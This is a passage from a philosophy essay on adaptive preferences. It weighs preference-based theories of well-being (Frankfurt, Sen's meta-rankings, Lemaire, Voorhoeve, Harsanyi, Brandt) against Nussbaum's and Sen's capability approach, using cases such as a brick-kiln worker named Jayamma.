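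It is also unclear why a preference that nobody has should give value to anything. One answer is that Jayamma might change her mind, so the offer of training is a kind of insurance. That is a good reason to want the offer, but it depends on preferences she may come to have. If we knew that she would carry bricks contentedly until she retired, she would not need the insurance, yet the theory would still imply that the second kiln is better for her. Fully idealized preferences are also merely possible, but their defenders can say that these preferences correct mistakes Jayamma herself would want to correct. A nearby preference need not correct any mistake, so it is hard to see why being able to satisfy it benefits her unless the opportunity is worth having anyway, as Sen would say. The theory therefore comes close to Sen's verdicts but explains them less convincingly.

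### Counting only what people care about now

Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, instead considers only people's actual attitudes and concludes that adaptive preferences count against idealizing. Many philosophers think that because oppression shapes what people care about, a theory of well-being must look at what they would care about in better conditions. Lemaire argues that erasing or replacing adaptive attitudes in this way is a mistake, and that a theory with no idealization can explain why a person's well-being should not be limited to fulfilling those attitudes.

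Lemaire (2016), in *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being*, had already made a fuller case for relying on actual attitudes. He adopts a strict version of Railton's idea that a person's good must engage her, on which something is good for her only if it would matter to her, as she now is, if she considered it. He adds the converse, that whatever does matter to her is good for her to some extent, even if it will disappoint her. His example is a young man who is wildly enthusiastic about becoming a philosopher but has little idea what the job involves and gets annoyed when anyone tries to explain. If he understood it, he would rather be a political activist. Some idealizing theories imply that activism is good for him and philosophy is not. Lemaire objects that activism does not appeal to the young man now, and that it would be paternalistic to give his enthusiasm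 no weight.

He can still criticise the young man's wish, because it rests on poor information and the career will stop being good for the young man when he stops wanting it. So it may be worth letting the young man find out what philosophers do, if his likely gains outweigh the enthusiasm he would lose. Similarly, a drug is good for an addict to some extent, but the addict would have a better life if he did not want it.

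If Jayamma would be indifferent to skilled work even when she thought about it, then on this view the work is not yet good for her in itself, though the extra pay could still help her provide for her children. An official could also argue that her well-being would be greater in future if she came to want the work and got it. But the official would still have to give weight to what she cares about now, including her refusal to become a servant, and could not dismiss it as a symptom of poverty. Not idealizing is attractive because discounting every attitude shaped by hardship might mean discounting much of what a poor woman values.

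It is hard to say why the new set of wants would be better than the old one. Lemaire says we can assess a set of wants partly by how easy it is to fulfil. By that measure, Jayamma's modest wants do very well, and Zinke's machine would supply the best set of all. Lemaire could reply that someone who wants more and gets it has a greater total of satisfied wants. But the machine would also produce the greatest total, because it can give people as many wants as there are facts and make each one as strong as possible.

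## Second-order desires and preferences about preferences

Few people would connect themselves to Zinke's machine, however satisfied it would make them. People care about which desires they have as well as whether those desires are satisfied. A preference about which preferences to have or act on is a *meta-preference*, which philosophers also call a second-order desire. Goodin relied on such preferences when he proposed ignoring desires that people wish they did not have.

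Meta-preferences might also explain what the capability approach adds. When Nussbaum criticises a want that poverty has produced, the woman who has it may reject it too. Sen says that people need a real choice between different lives, and they may want that choice so that they have room to change their own preferences. If so, Sen and Nussbaum have drawn attention to preferences that economists neglect, but we can still capture what they add with preferences alone.

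### Frankfurt's three addicts

Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, argues that persons differ from other creatures because they care which of their desires they act on. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order one. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he might even arrange things so that he can't. More often, someone who wants to have a desire also wants to act on it, which Frankfurt calls a second-order *volition*.

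He then compares three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to stop. He wants the second desire to win, but it never does. The wanton addict may feel the same conflict, and may be clever about getting the drug, but he does not care which desire wins. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and if his craving began to fade he would try to revive it.

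All three take the drug, so their choices look the same, but only the unwilling addict takes it against his will. Frankfurt was explaining freedom rather than well-being, but a preference theorist can add that people are better off when they act on the wants they want to have. This explains, without relying on anyone else's opinion of drugs, why addiction is bad for the unwilling addict.

### Sen's ranking of rankings

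Sen arrived at a similar structure by criticising economics. Economists usually use a single ranking to describe a person's interests, choices and values. *Rational Fools* (1977) argues that we need a richer structure, because people do not pursue their own interests in everything they do. As the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains, Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. Someone who tries to stop torture acts from sympathy if hearing about it makes her ill, and from commitment if it leaves her no worse off but she acts because torture is wrong. Harsanyi had already separated people's ethical preferences from their subjective ones, but having two rankings does not settle what to do when they conflict. Sen proposes ranking the rankings themselves. For example, someone who prefers lamb to vegetarian food may wish she preferred the vegetarian food, and may order it for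 that reason.

Suppose Jayamma could have either of these orderings, from best to worst:

- *Resigned:* carrying bricks, moulding bricks, domestic service
- *Hopeful:* moulding bricks, carrying bricks, domestic service

Suppose also that her present ordering is the resigned one, so she would turn down training if the owner offered it. But she wishes she were less resigned, and ranks the hopeful ordering above her own. Her meta-ranking then supports the capability theorist's verdict that she should have the chance to mould bricks. It is also consistent with her refusal to become a servant, which is part of both orderings. An official could ask her whether she is glad to feel as she does, without having to work out what she would want with perfect knowledge.

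People do reject wants in this way. Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, describes someone whose upbringing taught her never to divorce. She still dreads divorce, though she no longer sees any justification for staying married. Hardship could leave a woman with a similar dread of asking for better work.

One complication is that, on Frankfurt's account, a person can want a desire to move her to act only if she already has it. If Jayamma is resigned but still has some wish to mould bricks, she resembles the unwilling addict. If she has no such wish, she can only wish that she had one, and the doctor's case shows that people may wish for a desire without wanting its object. Another complication is that Sen introduced rankings of rankings to express moral judgements, and he thinks commitment separates what people choose from what benefits them. Someone may want to prefer vegetarian food for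 the sake of the lambs, which does not make the meal better for her. A preference theorist who wants to measure Jayamma's well-being should therefore count only the meta-preferences she has for her own sake.

### Wanting to keep options open

A meta-preference can also explain why it might matter to Jayamma that women can train as moulders, even if she still prefers to carry bricks. She may want to hold her preferences because they suit her and not because nothing else is on offer. A kiln that trains women then satisfies her meta-preference and one that excludes them frustrates it, although she carries bricks at both. This explanation is more convincing than Baber's appeal to nearby preferences because it relies on a preference Jayamma actually has. The meta-preference is also more than a wish for insurance, since she could have it even if she were certain she would never change her mind.

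Not everyone wants their options kept open, though. Frankfurt's doctor would rather have no way of taking the drug. Voorhoeve points out that loving partners take steps to maintain their love, and that committed artists want to go on appreciating art. Such people may be glad to have fewer temptations. Nussbaum wants every citizen to have the central capabilities, including those who would never use them and do not care about having them. But meta-preferences support this only for people who want to have those capabilities.

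### When the endorsement has adapted too

Nussbaum writes that unjust conditions deform people's choices and "even their wishes for their own lives". She begins her chapter on adaptive preferences with a passage from Rabindranath Tagore's "Letter from a Wife", whose narrator says that women "feel ashamed to be upset about the injustice they encounter". This shame is a second-order attitude that works against the desire for anything better.

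Suppose Meera's parents raised her to serve. She sometimes longs to study, but she is ashamed of this and wishes she wanted only to look after the household. She is like the unwilling addict, who wishes he did not crave the drug. If we side with her second-order volition, we will help her get rid of her longing to study, the desire that a capability theorist would most like to encourage.

If the longing disappears, Meera comes to resemble the willing addict. Frankfurt doesn't restrict people's grounds for forming second-order volitions, and allows that they may be capricious. He even considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately addicted, and concludes that both people may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. That may be right about responsibility. But if we judge Meera's well-being only by whether she has the wants she wants to have, we must conclude that training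 her to be servile does her no harm, as long as it also makes her want to have servile wants.

Better information will correct some of these meta-preferences. A comment on the LessWrong post *wanting to want* discusses Larry, who wishes he did not have homosexual desires. The commenter suspects that this wish comes from a mistaken belief, perhaps that a supernatural being would take offence. But the commenter reaches this diagnosis by assuming that consensual sex and romance are good unless they interfere with something more important, which is a view about what is good for people that Larry does not share.

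Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, tries to use agreement between people to give capability measures a firmer basis, after the economist Martin Ravallion had complained that indices such as the Human Development Index lack a good justification for their weights. Silva-Leander assumes that self-centred preferences can differ from person to person, and defines meta-preferences as those that the members of a group share when they look beyond their own circumstances. If someone chooses *x* over *y*, at least one of these two kinds of preference must favour *x*, but we cannot tell which.

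We can infer more from several people's choices, because Silva-Leander assumes that their self-centred motives are independent. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that self-interest favours *x* for any one person who chooses it. If ten people choose *x*, the chance that self-interest favours it for all ten is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent. If self-interest doesn't favour it for all ten, at least one of them must have a meta-preference for *x*, which the others share by definition. On these assumptions, the chance that the group has a meta-preference for *x* is at least 94 per cent.

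The assumption of independence is weakest where people have suffered the same deprivation. If ten women turn down training, it may be because they all grew up hearing that moulding is men's work, and the calculation would then count their resignation as a principle. The definition also leaves out a woman who is the only one in her village to wish she wanted more.

### Why the higher order should win

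Meera still longs to study, and it is unclear why her wish about that longing should count for more than the longing itself. Watson argues that Frankfurt gives us no reason to think it should. Second-order volitions are "themselves simply desires", so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. Meera might not care which of her second-order desires wins. If we appealed to a third-order desire to settle the matter, we would have to ask why that one has authority, and so on without end.

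Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He says that people can end it by identifying decisively with one of their desires, because this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson replies that merely refusing to go any higher is arbitrary. If the commitment gives the desire its authority, we don't need the hierarchy, since people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. Frankfurt later appealed instead to a person's satisfaction with her motives, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". This may stop the regress, but it is a poor test for adaptive preferences, because Sen and Nussbaum worry most about people who have stopped resisting.

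Watson thinks that authority comes from a person's values, the ends and principles she would say, in a calm and honest moment, make for a good and defensible life. People usually ask what is worth doing, not which of their desires they would like to act on, and they often come to value things they had never wanted. The women in Andhra Pradesh may have done this when they began to demand clean water. On Watson's account, second-order volitions mostly follow from judgements about what is worth doing. If Meera decides that studying is worthwhile, she will also want her wish to study to prevail.

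This is close to Sen's remark that we want things because we value them. If Watson is right, meta-preferences may match a capability theorist's verdict without being the reason for it. But his account does not show that capabilities are the reason either, since the values he means are still the person's own. Meera, for example, might calmly describe a life of service as the best one for her.

### Paul before and after

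Voorhoeve uses Paul, the artist who would hate to become a banker, to show that preferences about preferences are also a problem for Arneson's measure of welfare. Paul's *limited* preferences rank situations, assuming his tastes and values stay the same. His *extended* preferences rank combinations of a situation and a set of preferences, such as being a rich banker with a banker's values. Voorhoeve thinks a preference measure of welfare should use extended preferences, because someone who did not mind which values he had could not be truly devoted to a cause, a friend or a partner.

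He scores the best combination 1 and the worst 0. For Paul as he is now, the best is to be a successful artist with an artist's values, and the worst is to be a struggling artist with a banker's values. Gambles between these two determine the other scores. Paul would be indifferent between his present life and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, so his present life scores 0.8. On this scale, Paul now gives the successful banker's life 0.3 and would later give it 1.

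Suppose we score each life by the preferences Paul would have while living it. Becoming a banker then raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1, so anything that helps him become one is worth more to him than anything that helps him remain an artist. This ignores his present interest in keeping his values. If we instead score every life by his present preferences, the change lowers his welfare to 0.3. But we would still call the change a loss years later, when he no longer held the values behind that score.

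Averaging the two rankings does not help much. If Paul spent thirty years with an artist's values and then ten with a banker's, an average weighted by time would imply that evening classes in art appreciation would make him better off, even if he now saw no value in them.

An ordinary change of taste causes no such difficulty. If a hedonist stops liking fish and starts liking steak, she can compare the two dinners by the pleasure they give her, because her extended preferences have not changed.

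Meera's case raises the same difficulty. Suppose going to school would lead her to value independence, and she now rates an independent life at 0.2 but would later rate it at 1. Her present ranking counts against going to school, while her later one counts in favour. But if we always trust the later ranking, we also have to approve of training an independent woman to be servile, as long as she is pleased with the result. To favour the schooling and reject the training, we have to judge how each changes the woman.

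### The history of an endorsement

Voorhoeve allows for this by setting aside changes caused by coercion, oppression, damage to a person's reasoning or "unduly limiting" circumstances. He says that such a history might discredit the person's later view of her own welfare. Other philosophers have made history part of the theory itself. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts Frankfurt, who looks at the structure of a person's desires, with philosophers such as Gerald Dworkin and John Christman, who look at the process that produced them. The paper finds difficulties with both approaches.

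A condition on how preferences were formed can still be about preferences if the person herself judges that history. Jayamma might resent how working at the kilns led her to expect so little, and we could then discount those low expectations. But Meera may be grateful to her parents for raising her to serve, in which case this test would not discount her preference for serving. If we then ask whether she endorses her gratitude, we return to Watson's regress.

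We could instead discount endorsements that have a bad history, whatever the person thinks of that history. This is fairly easy with hypnosis or lies, because we can object to bypassing or misleading a person's judgement without deciding what she ought to want. But poverty and custom often leave her reasoning intact and give her few kinds of life to consider. Every upbringing limits a child's options, so we can call Meera's *unduly* limiting only if we have some idea of which options people should have. Nussbaum's list of capabilities supplies such an idea, but a preference theorist who borrows it is no longer relying only on preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* calls the line between ordinary influences and those that undermine autonomy "extremely elusive", although philosophers widely agree that brainwashing and addiction undermine it.

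Discounting Meera's wish to serve also leaves us with no ranking to replace it. Asking what she would have endorsed after a better upbringing might not give a single answer, because there are many better upbringings, and after some of them she might have chosen to run a household anyway.

Whether meta-preferences support the capability theorist's verdicts therefore depends on how people feel about their own resignation. If Jayamma is resigned and wishes she were not, her meta-preference supports opening the moulding jobs to women, and asking her about it would reveal something we could not learn from her choices. If she is resigned and thinks women ought to be, her meta-preference supports leaving her as she is. A capability theorist would still say that the kiln wrongs her, but could not derive that verdict from her meta-preferences without first deciding that some of them should not count.

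## The capability view, and whether its list rests on informed endorsement

If Jayamma's treatment at the kiln wrongs her regardless of what she thinks of her own resignation, a capability theorist needs another basis for saying which opportunities people ought to have. Sen would leave the selection to public discussion among the people concerned, while Nussbaum has written a list. A defender of preferences can challenge both answers, because what people want on reflection seems to influence the discussion Sen proposes and to have helped Nussbaum write her list.

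### Sen's refusal to write a list

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Sen, describes capabilities as real opportunities to do and be what people "have reason to value". Sen declines to give a definitive list of those things. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he explains that people assess capabilities for many purposes, such as measuring poverty or monitoring human rights, and that each purpose requires public reasoning to select the relevant capabilities and weigh them against one another. He compares a "fixed and final" list to a mausoleum because it would ignore anything people learned later.

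Part of Sen's dispute with Nussbaum disappears once we separate the general approach from the theories that people build with it. Robeyns (2017) points out in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* that no single list of capabilities could suit every use. A charity assessing a village project needs a different list from a convention drafting a constitution. But Sen and Nussbaum still disagree about who should draw up the list for a given purpose. Sen thinks the people whom the policy will affect should do it. Robeyns connects this view with his work in social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences and interests into collective decisions.

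We can compare some lives before agreeing on weights. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen says that one life has a higher standard than another if it has more of at least one valuable thing and no less of any other. If only health, income and skill matter, moulding bricks ranks above carrying them because it is better in all three respects. If we add the company of the other carriers, which moulders have less of, this rule no longer ranks the two jobs, and we have to decide how much company matters. So whether the rule can rank two lives can depend on what people choose to include.

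Having "reason to value" something also requires more than valuing it, since people can value things without good reason. Sen wants people to examine their values without a theorist telling them what to conclude. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that this procedure still relies on perfectionist assumptions about which ways of living are better.

### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

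Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, starts from the dignity of a human being and asks what opportunities a life worthy of that dignity must include. She arrives at ten:

1. *Life:* living to a normal age.
2. *Bodily health:* including reproductive health, food and shelter.
3. *Bodily integrity:* moving about freely, being safe from assault, and having choices about sex and reproduction.
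4. *Senses, imagination and thought:* using them with the help of an adequate education and the protection of free expression.
5. *Emotions:* being able to love, grieve and feel justified anger.
6. *Practical reason:* forming one's own idea of a good life and thinking critically about it.
7. *Affiliation:* living with other people and having the social basis for self-respect.
8. *Other species:* living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
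9. *Play:* being able to laugh and enjoy recreation.
10. *Control over one's environment:* taking part in politics, and holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

A society is fully just only if it guarantees every citizen each of these up to some threshold. Neither wealth nor doing well on the other nine makes up for a shortfall in one. Nussbaum leaves the details to each country's citizens, legislators and courts. The standard is deliberately high. Nussbaum (2014) compares the list to a national constitution, and says no country fully meets the demands of her list or of its own constitution.

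Jayamma's employers deny her the chance to seek skilled work on equal terms with men, so on this view she has grounds for complaint whether or not she feels wronged. But nobody may force her to become a moulder, because the state aims to secure the capability, not the functioning. Nussbaum gives the example of the American Amish, who believe it is wrong for them to take part in politics but can still support everyone's right to vote.

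Nussbaum thinks Sen needs a list too. He often writes as if freedom in general were the goal, but a factory's freedom to pollute limits other people's freedom to enjoy clean air. Asking how much people care about each freedom won't tell us which ones to protect. Some motorcyclists would pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the vote, yet Nussbaum thinks only the vote is a basic entitlement. When she raised such problems in a public discussion in 2001, Sen replied that freedom is always good in itself, though people can misuse it, just as men can misuse their strength. Nussbaum answers that some freedoms are unjust by definition, such as a husband's freedom to rape his wife without penalty.

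She also objects that letting each nation decide whether girls need schooling would defer to the subjective preferences that Sen has criticised throughout his career. This is partly unfair, since Sen asks for reasoned discussion, not a count of existing wants. But a village meeting at which only the men speak could easily leave training for women off its list. Sen could say that such a meeting is not proper public reasoning. He would then have to say what proper reasoning requires, and the obvious answers, such as education, free speech and freedom from intimidation, are already on Nussbaum's list.

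### The argument from intrinsic worth

In 1944, soon after a severe famine struck Bengal, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people near Calcutta about their health. Among widowers, 45.6 per cent described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows. Nussbaum, who takes the figures from Sen, notes that widows tend to be especially deprived of food and health care. If so, many of these women were probably in poor health without complaining of it.

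Sen and Nussbaum use cases like this to argue that some deprivations matter in themselves. The argument runs as follows:

1. An undernourished widow lacks something she needs, whether or not she minds.
2. If she stopped minding altogether, she would still be undernourished, and this would still be bad for her.
3. So being undernourished is not bad for her only because it makes her dissatisfied.
4. A standard for judging how she is doing should therefore count nourishment directly, and not only when she complains.

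In the passage Nussbaum quotes, Sen says that such a failure is "not made important only because he or she incurs dissatisfaction or disutility". By saying "only", Sen allows that if the widow were unhappy, her unhappiness would matter too.

The argument is strong against anyone who measures well-being by satisfaction. But Harsanyi can accept all four steps, because he never said that food matters only to people who mind going without it. On his view, food matters to the widow because she would want it if she knew the facts, so he can easily explain why it matters even if she is wrong about her own health. To count against his view, the argument needs the further claim that this informed desire is not what makes food good for her.

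Scanlon (1996) defends that claim in *The Status of Well-Being*. He imagines that he would strongly want to speak French if he fully appreciated how it would change his life. He would then have a reason to learn it, and doing so would probably make his life better. But the reason is the enjoyment and other benefits of speaking French. The fact that he would want to learn if he knew about these benefits adds nothing to that reason. Similarly, the widow would want more food if she understood her condition, and what food would do for her body explains both why she would want it and why it is good for her.

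Harsanyi can reply that speaking French is good for Scanlon only because Scanlon wants the conversation and enjoyment it brings, just as Harsanyi traced the value of friendship to our need for company. He would then be conceding that the explanation does not end with an informed desire for French, but he would still end it with some other desire. Scanlon would say that people want conversation because it is worth having. Cases such as learning French cannot easily settle this disagreement, because both men agree about which things are good for people and disagree about the last step in explaining why.

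### The institutional argument

Nussbaum takes a second argument from the philosopher John Rawls and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Rawls wrote that a society's institutions largely determine what kind of people its members want to be. Sunstein cites the endowment effect, the finding that people value an item more when they already own it than when they could buy it. Since laws decide who owns what, they also influence how much people want things.

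Suppose the law in a village leaves all land to sons. A daughter who has never owned land may offer little for a field, while her brother demands a high price for his. An official who compares the two figures will conclude that land matters more to men. If the law had favoured daughters, the official might have concluded the opposite.

The argument can be set out like this:

1. Laws and institutions partly produce people's preferences.
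2. Harsanyi and Brandt want to use people's preferences to choose basic laws and institutions.
3. If existing institutions helped to produce those preferences, relying on them will tend to favour the existing institutions.
4. A test that favours whatever is already in place cannot justify it.

Sunstein concludes that we should use institutions to create free preferences rather than model institutions on preferences. Nussbaum calls this a new version of the argument from adaptation, but thinks it is especially damaging to anyone who wants preferences to settle the design of a constitution.

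A cautious conclusion is that preferences cannot fully justify the institution that produced them. Dismissing all such preferences as evidence would go too far. Schools produce the desire to read, and a government programme encouraged the women in Andhra Pradesh to demand clean water. If these preferences were worthless as evidence, Nussbaum could not use the women's satisfaction to support the programme. Even the cautious conclusion is a serious problem for justifications based on actual preferences. A defender of idealized preferences would ask what the brother and sister would want if they fully understood life under both inheritance laws. This removes the official's crude bias, but the siblings might still disagree.

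### Is the list informed preference under another name?

A sceptic might say that Nussbaum doesn't need to appeal to dignity. Her ten items look like things almost anyone would want if they were well informed and unafraid, and she revised the list after asking people what they thought. Perhaps the items are good because people would endorse them, in which case the list summarizes idealized preferences.

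Nussbaum provides much of the sceptic's evidence herself. In the second chapter of *Women and Human Development*, she accepts that her list agrees in many respects with what an informed-desire approach would probably produce. She says desire helped her discover what belongs on the list and has an "ancillary" role in justifying it.

These admissions are less damaging than they sound, because one might claim three different things about informed endorsement: that it is evidence that the list is right, that it is part of what justifies using the list in politics, or that it makes the items good. The idealized-preference view implies the third claim. Similarly, a jury's guilty verdict is evidence that the defendant is guilty and part of what justifies the judge in passing sentence, but it does not make the defendant guilty.

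### Endorsement as evidence

Nussbaum treats endorsement as evidence. Early versions of her list gave little space to property, partly because she associated property rights with American libertarians who opposed redistribution. In India she found that women cared deeply about inheriting on equal terms with men and having land in their own names. She decided her thinking had been muddled and gave property a more prominent place.

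Nussbaum added the capability to live in relation to other species because Scandinavian participants in her project insisted that no life could be truly human without it. Some participants from South Asia disliked animals and thought it a romantic flourish to include nature while people were suffering. Nussbaum says this disagreement should make us less confident about the item, but she has kept it. That makes sense if informed endorsement is evidence that something is good, but if endorsement were what made it good, she would have had to say that nature is good only for those who endorse it.

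Nussbaum gives most weight to the fact that people who gain the central capabilities do not want to go back. Women who learn to read are glad they did. Vasanti would not return to accepting violence from her husband, and the women in Andhra Pradesh would not give up their new standards of cleanliness. Nussbaum says that none of these stories could plausibly be told in reverse. She borrows Elster's distinction between adaptive preferences, which tend to change back when circumstances do, and preferences that come from learning, which usually don't. The desire for contact with nature seems to her more like the adaptive kind, since people can get used to living with it or without it.

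People may also refuse to go back because they dislike giving up whatever they have, as Sunstein's endowment effect suggests. But this cannot fully explain what happened in Andhra Pradesh, because the same tendency should have made the women cling to their old way of life. A more serious difficulty is that people seldom want to give up luxuries either, so refusing to go back cannot show that something is a basic entitlement. The stories may also be unrepresentative, since Nussbaum admits that her focus on women in self-help groups gives the subject an optimistic slant.

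Some women do return to the home after working outside it, or to the veil after giving it up. Nussbaum replies that they are changing what they do, not giving up their capabilities as citizens. Her example is Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted having stopped wearing the veil and in some ways wished to return to it. When a political lobby asked her to help make veiling compulsory for all Pakistani women, she vehemently refused. She thought the problem was men's conduct, and that men should restrain themselves rather than deprive women of a choice.

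The case shows that someone can prefer a traditional way of life without wanting the law to impose it. It is weaker evidence that Hamida Khala valued her own option to go unveiled, since her objection was about what men and the state may do to other women. Nussbaum says that refuting her own view would require finding women who had experienced all the central capabilities and, with full information and no intimidation, chose to deny them to all women. That test is very hard to meet, because a woman who might be glad to lose an option herself but thinks it wrong to take it from anyone else would not count as a counterexample.

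Nussbaum acknowledges that some experienced women in Iran apparently did campaign for general restrictions, but she thinks it extremely unlikely that they foresaw or wanted the repressive regime that followed. She may be right, but this is Harsanyi's kind of reply, since it discounts what the women campaigned for on the ground that they lacked information. She adds that the regime has been unstable because it thwarts central capabilities, though it had lasted about two decades when she wrote.

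In his 1985 lectures, Sen also allows that desires can be evidence of what people value, and that this can give us a reason to help other people get what they want. But because hardship weakens desire, he would put more trust in what people say they value after thinking and arguing about it.

### Endorsement as part of the justification

Nussbaum gives two reasons for letting informed desire help justify the list. The first is stability: political principles should last because citizens support them, not because opposing groups have reached a truce, so it matters whether informed people would want to live by them. The second is respect. She follows Aristotle in thinking of desire as reaching for what seems good, not as a blind push. If desire is an intelligent part of a person, then part of respecting people in politics is consulting what they want.

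She even calls desire "partially constitutive of the goodness of the capabilities, for political purposes". This concedes less to preferentism than it seems to, as her hypothetical case shows. If the vast majority of people failed to desire these capabilities over a long period, we would lose one very important political reason for guaranteeing them, but we might still have arguments for thinking them good for people. So a lack of endorsement would weaken the case for putting the capabilities in a constitution, but it wouldn't show that people were just as well off without them.

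The institutional argument is also a problem for Nussbaum. If regimes shape desires, a bad regime could justify itself by pointing to the desires it has produced. She replies that culture does not shape people completely. The ancient philosopher Sextus Empiricus said that no argument can convince a hungry and thirsty person that he is neither, and Nussbaum thinks that desires for health, mobility, security and the use of reason are also fairly permanent. This is convincing about food, but less so about voting or owning land. She also admits that aggression is as much a part of human nature as hunger, so we still have to judge which lasting desires politics should serve.

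Nussbaum uses her list of ten capabilities to decide which habitual preferences count in social choice. A preference that comes from habit counts if it is for having one of the capabilities, but not if it is against having one. This is consistent because she isn't trying to derive the list from preferences; if she were, it would be arbitrary. But preferences selected using the list cannot give it much independent support. Nussbaum tries to avoid this difficulty by looking for agreement among people who are free from intimidation and desperate need, though these conditions already reflect values on the list.

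Nussbaum thinks that informed desire and the list will come to agree, but only over several generations. In Tagore's story "Haimanti", a young husband sees that his family's cruelty is destroying his wife's health. He loves her and could take her away, but he obeys his father, and she dies. He understands his own cowardice, and Nussbaum doubts that he has a better self beneath his habits for any procedure to bring out. As long as many men are like him, she would rely on the list instead of waiting for informed agreement. She ends the chapter by placing herself "squarely in the camp of the substantive good".

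### Scanlon's reasons for leaving desire out

Scanlon (1991), in *Value, Desire, and Quality of Life*, rejects desire theories both as accounts of individual well-being and as a basis for moral argument. Nussbaum reports that, on his view, desires matter to an account of the quality of life only because satisfying them may bring pleasure or because they may point us towards things that are good on other grounds. In both cases, we can leave desire out of the account once we have identified the pleasure or the other good.

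Nussbaum asks what those other grounds are, and how anyone could defend a list of goods to the people who must live by it without mentioning what they want. She also appeals to respect. Scanlon had argued in an earlier paper that if we consult people's desires out of respect, then respect is the substantive good and desire again has no weight of its own. Nussbaum accepts much of this, but she thinks it leaves out why respecting people involves giving weight to their desires. In her view, it does because people are active and striving beings, and their reaching for something has some importance in itself.

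Nussbaum describes her differences with Scanlon as narrow, and some of their disagreement is about words. Scanlon separates choice from desire, whereas Nussbaum treats choice as a kind of desire. He also gives people's own commitments more importance than his attack on desire suggests. In his 1996 lecture, Scanlon argues that succeeding in one's rational aims makes one's life go better. Nobody can pursue everything worthwhile, so it matters which aims a person has taken up. If Jayamma's aim is to bring up her children well, succeeding in it is good for her partly because it is her aim. But the aim must also be worth having for reasons other than her wanting it.

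### What Sen and Nussbaum can concede

Neither Sen nor Nussbaum accepts that informed endorsement makes the central capabilities good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* suggests that if everyone's desires were informed, Nussbaum would accept a desire-based procedure as a primary justification for her approach. That is hard to reconcile with what she says about intrinsic worth. She doubts that a procedure would be the right way to justify our interest in liberty and justice, even if it reliably picked them out.

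She still expects her approach and the preferentist's to agree about most of the list over the long run and under decent conditions, and she would be less confident in any item that informed people did not want. She can also agree that politics needs their support. But she would ask the preferentist to accept that the list takes priority when it conflicts with what informed people want.

Sen can concede more about procedure, because he wants people to select and weight the capabilities according to their considered values. He also allows that desire is part of what makes a few activities valuable, such as satisfying curiosity or making love. A preferentist might therefore replace "what she would desire" with "what she would value on reflection". This would bring the two views very close, and Sen could accept it as a description of how a community should choose its list. But he also says that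 people desire things because they value them, and he speaks of what they have *reason* to value. That suggests that careful reflection helps people discover what is worth having, rather than making it worth having.

Each side could also keep most of its theory. Scanlon points out that Sen's capability sets measure what social institutions are responsible for providing, not everything that makes a life go well. Two people with the same capabilities may differ greatly in happiness and success. Nussbaum likewise offers her list as a basis for politics, not as a complete account of the good. So a preferentist could say that Jayamma's well-being depends on what she would want on full reflection, and also that her society owes her an equal chance of skilled work. But if society owes her that chance even when she would not want it on reflection, the preferentist must base the obligation on something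 other than her informed preferences.

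## Whether the filter presupposes an account of the good

What Jayamma would want on reflection depends on what we count as reflection. If we correct only her false beliefs and bad logic, she may still want very little for herself, because thinking that one deserves little is not obviously a mistake of fact or logic. If we also require her to be unafraid and to respect herself, she will probably want more, but we seem to have chosen those requirements because we already thought it better for people to be confident than submissive.

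If defenders of idealized preferences filter only for errors of fact and logic, the filter may be too weak to remove the preferences that worry Sen and Nussbaum. A filter strong enough to remove them seems to contain a view of what is good for people. Nussbaum thinks any procedure we could accept will have so many values in it that it "collapses, in effect, into a substantive good approach". If she is right, the preference view loses the advantage Harsanyi and Arneson claim for it, that it needs no list of goods.

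### Values in Harsanyi's and Brandt's procedures

Nussbaum has few objections to the mildest corrections. The economist Christopher Bliss, who defends preferences as a measure of the standard of living, accepts that people in a poor country may not realise how unhealthy they are and that an expert may know better. Nussbaum compares such a correction to giving someone a pair of glasses.

Harsanyi also wants people to be in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". Nussbaum applies this phrase to particular women. Vasanti was afraid of her husband and terrified of what would become of her if she left him. Mrinal, the narrator of Tagore's "Letter from a Wife", had to overcome the torpor produced by years of contempt before she could decide to leave her husband. Neither state of mind looks conducive to rational choice. But if Harsanyi's condition rules out fear, subordination and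 a low sense of one's own worth, it takes him far from the preference-based view he started with, and Nussbaum cannot tell whether he intends this.

She also finds a moral ideal behind Harsanyi's exclusion of sadism and envy. He says that the part of a person with these feelings has no claim to a hearing in the moral community, which sounds to her more Kantian than utilitarian. This criticism is less damaging, because the exclusion is not part of his account of what is good for the malicious person.

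Brandt tried harder to keep values out, but Nussbaum points out that his ban on prestige and evaluative language reflects a high regard for independence. She therefore denies that his method is value-free, though she shares that regard because oppressed women often say one thing in front of their oppressors and another to people they trust.

The therapy may also remove too much if it dissolves whatever a culture has instilled. An untutored child would have no aversion to marrying someone of another race, but might also lack an aversion to cruelty or a passion for justice, both of which Brandt would want to keep. Nussbaum thinks Elster's view has a similar fault, because he distrusts any desire that has been scaled down to fit a person's circumstances without her control or awareness. As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Most people give up such ambitions in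 the way Elster distrusts, and often they are no worse off.

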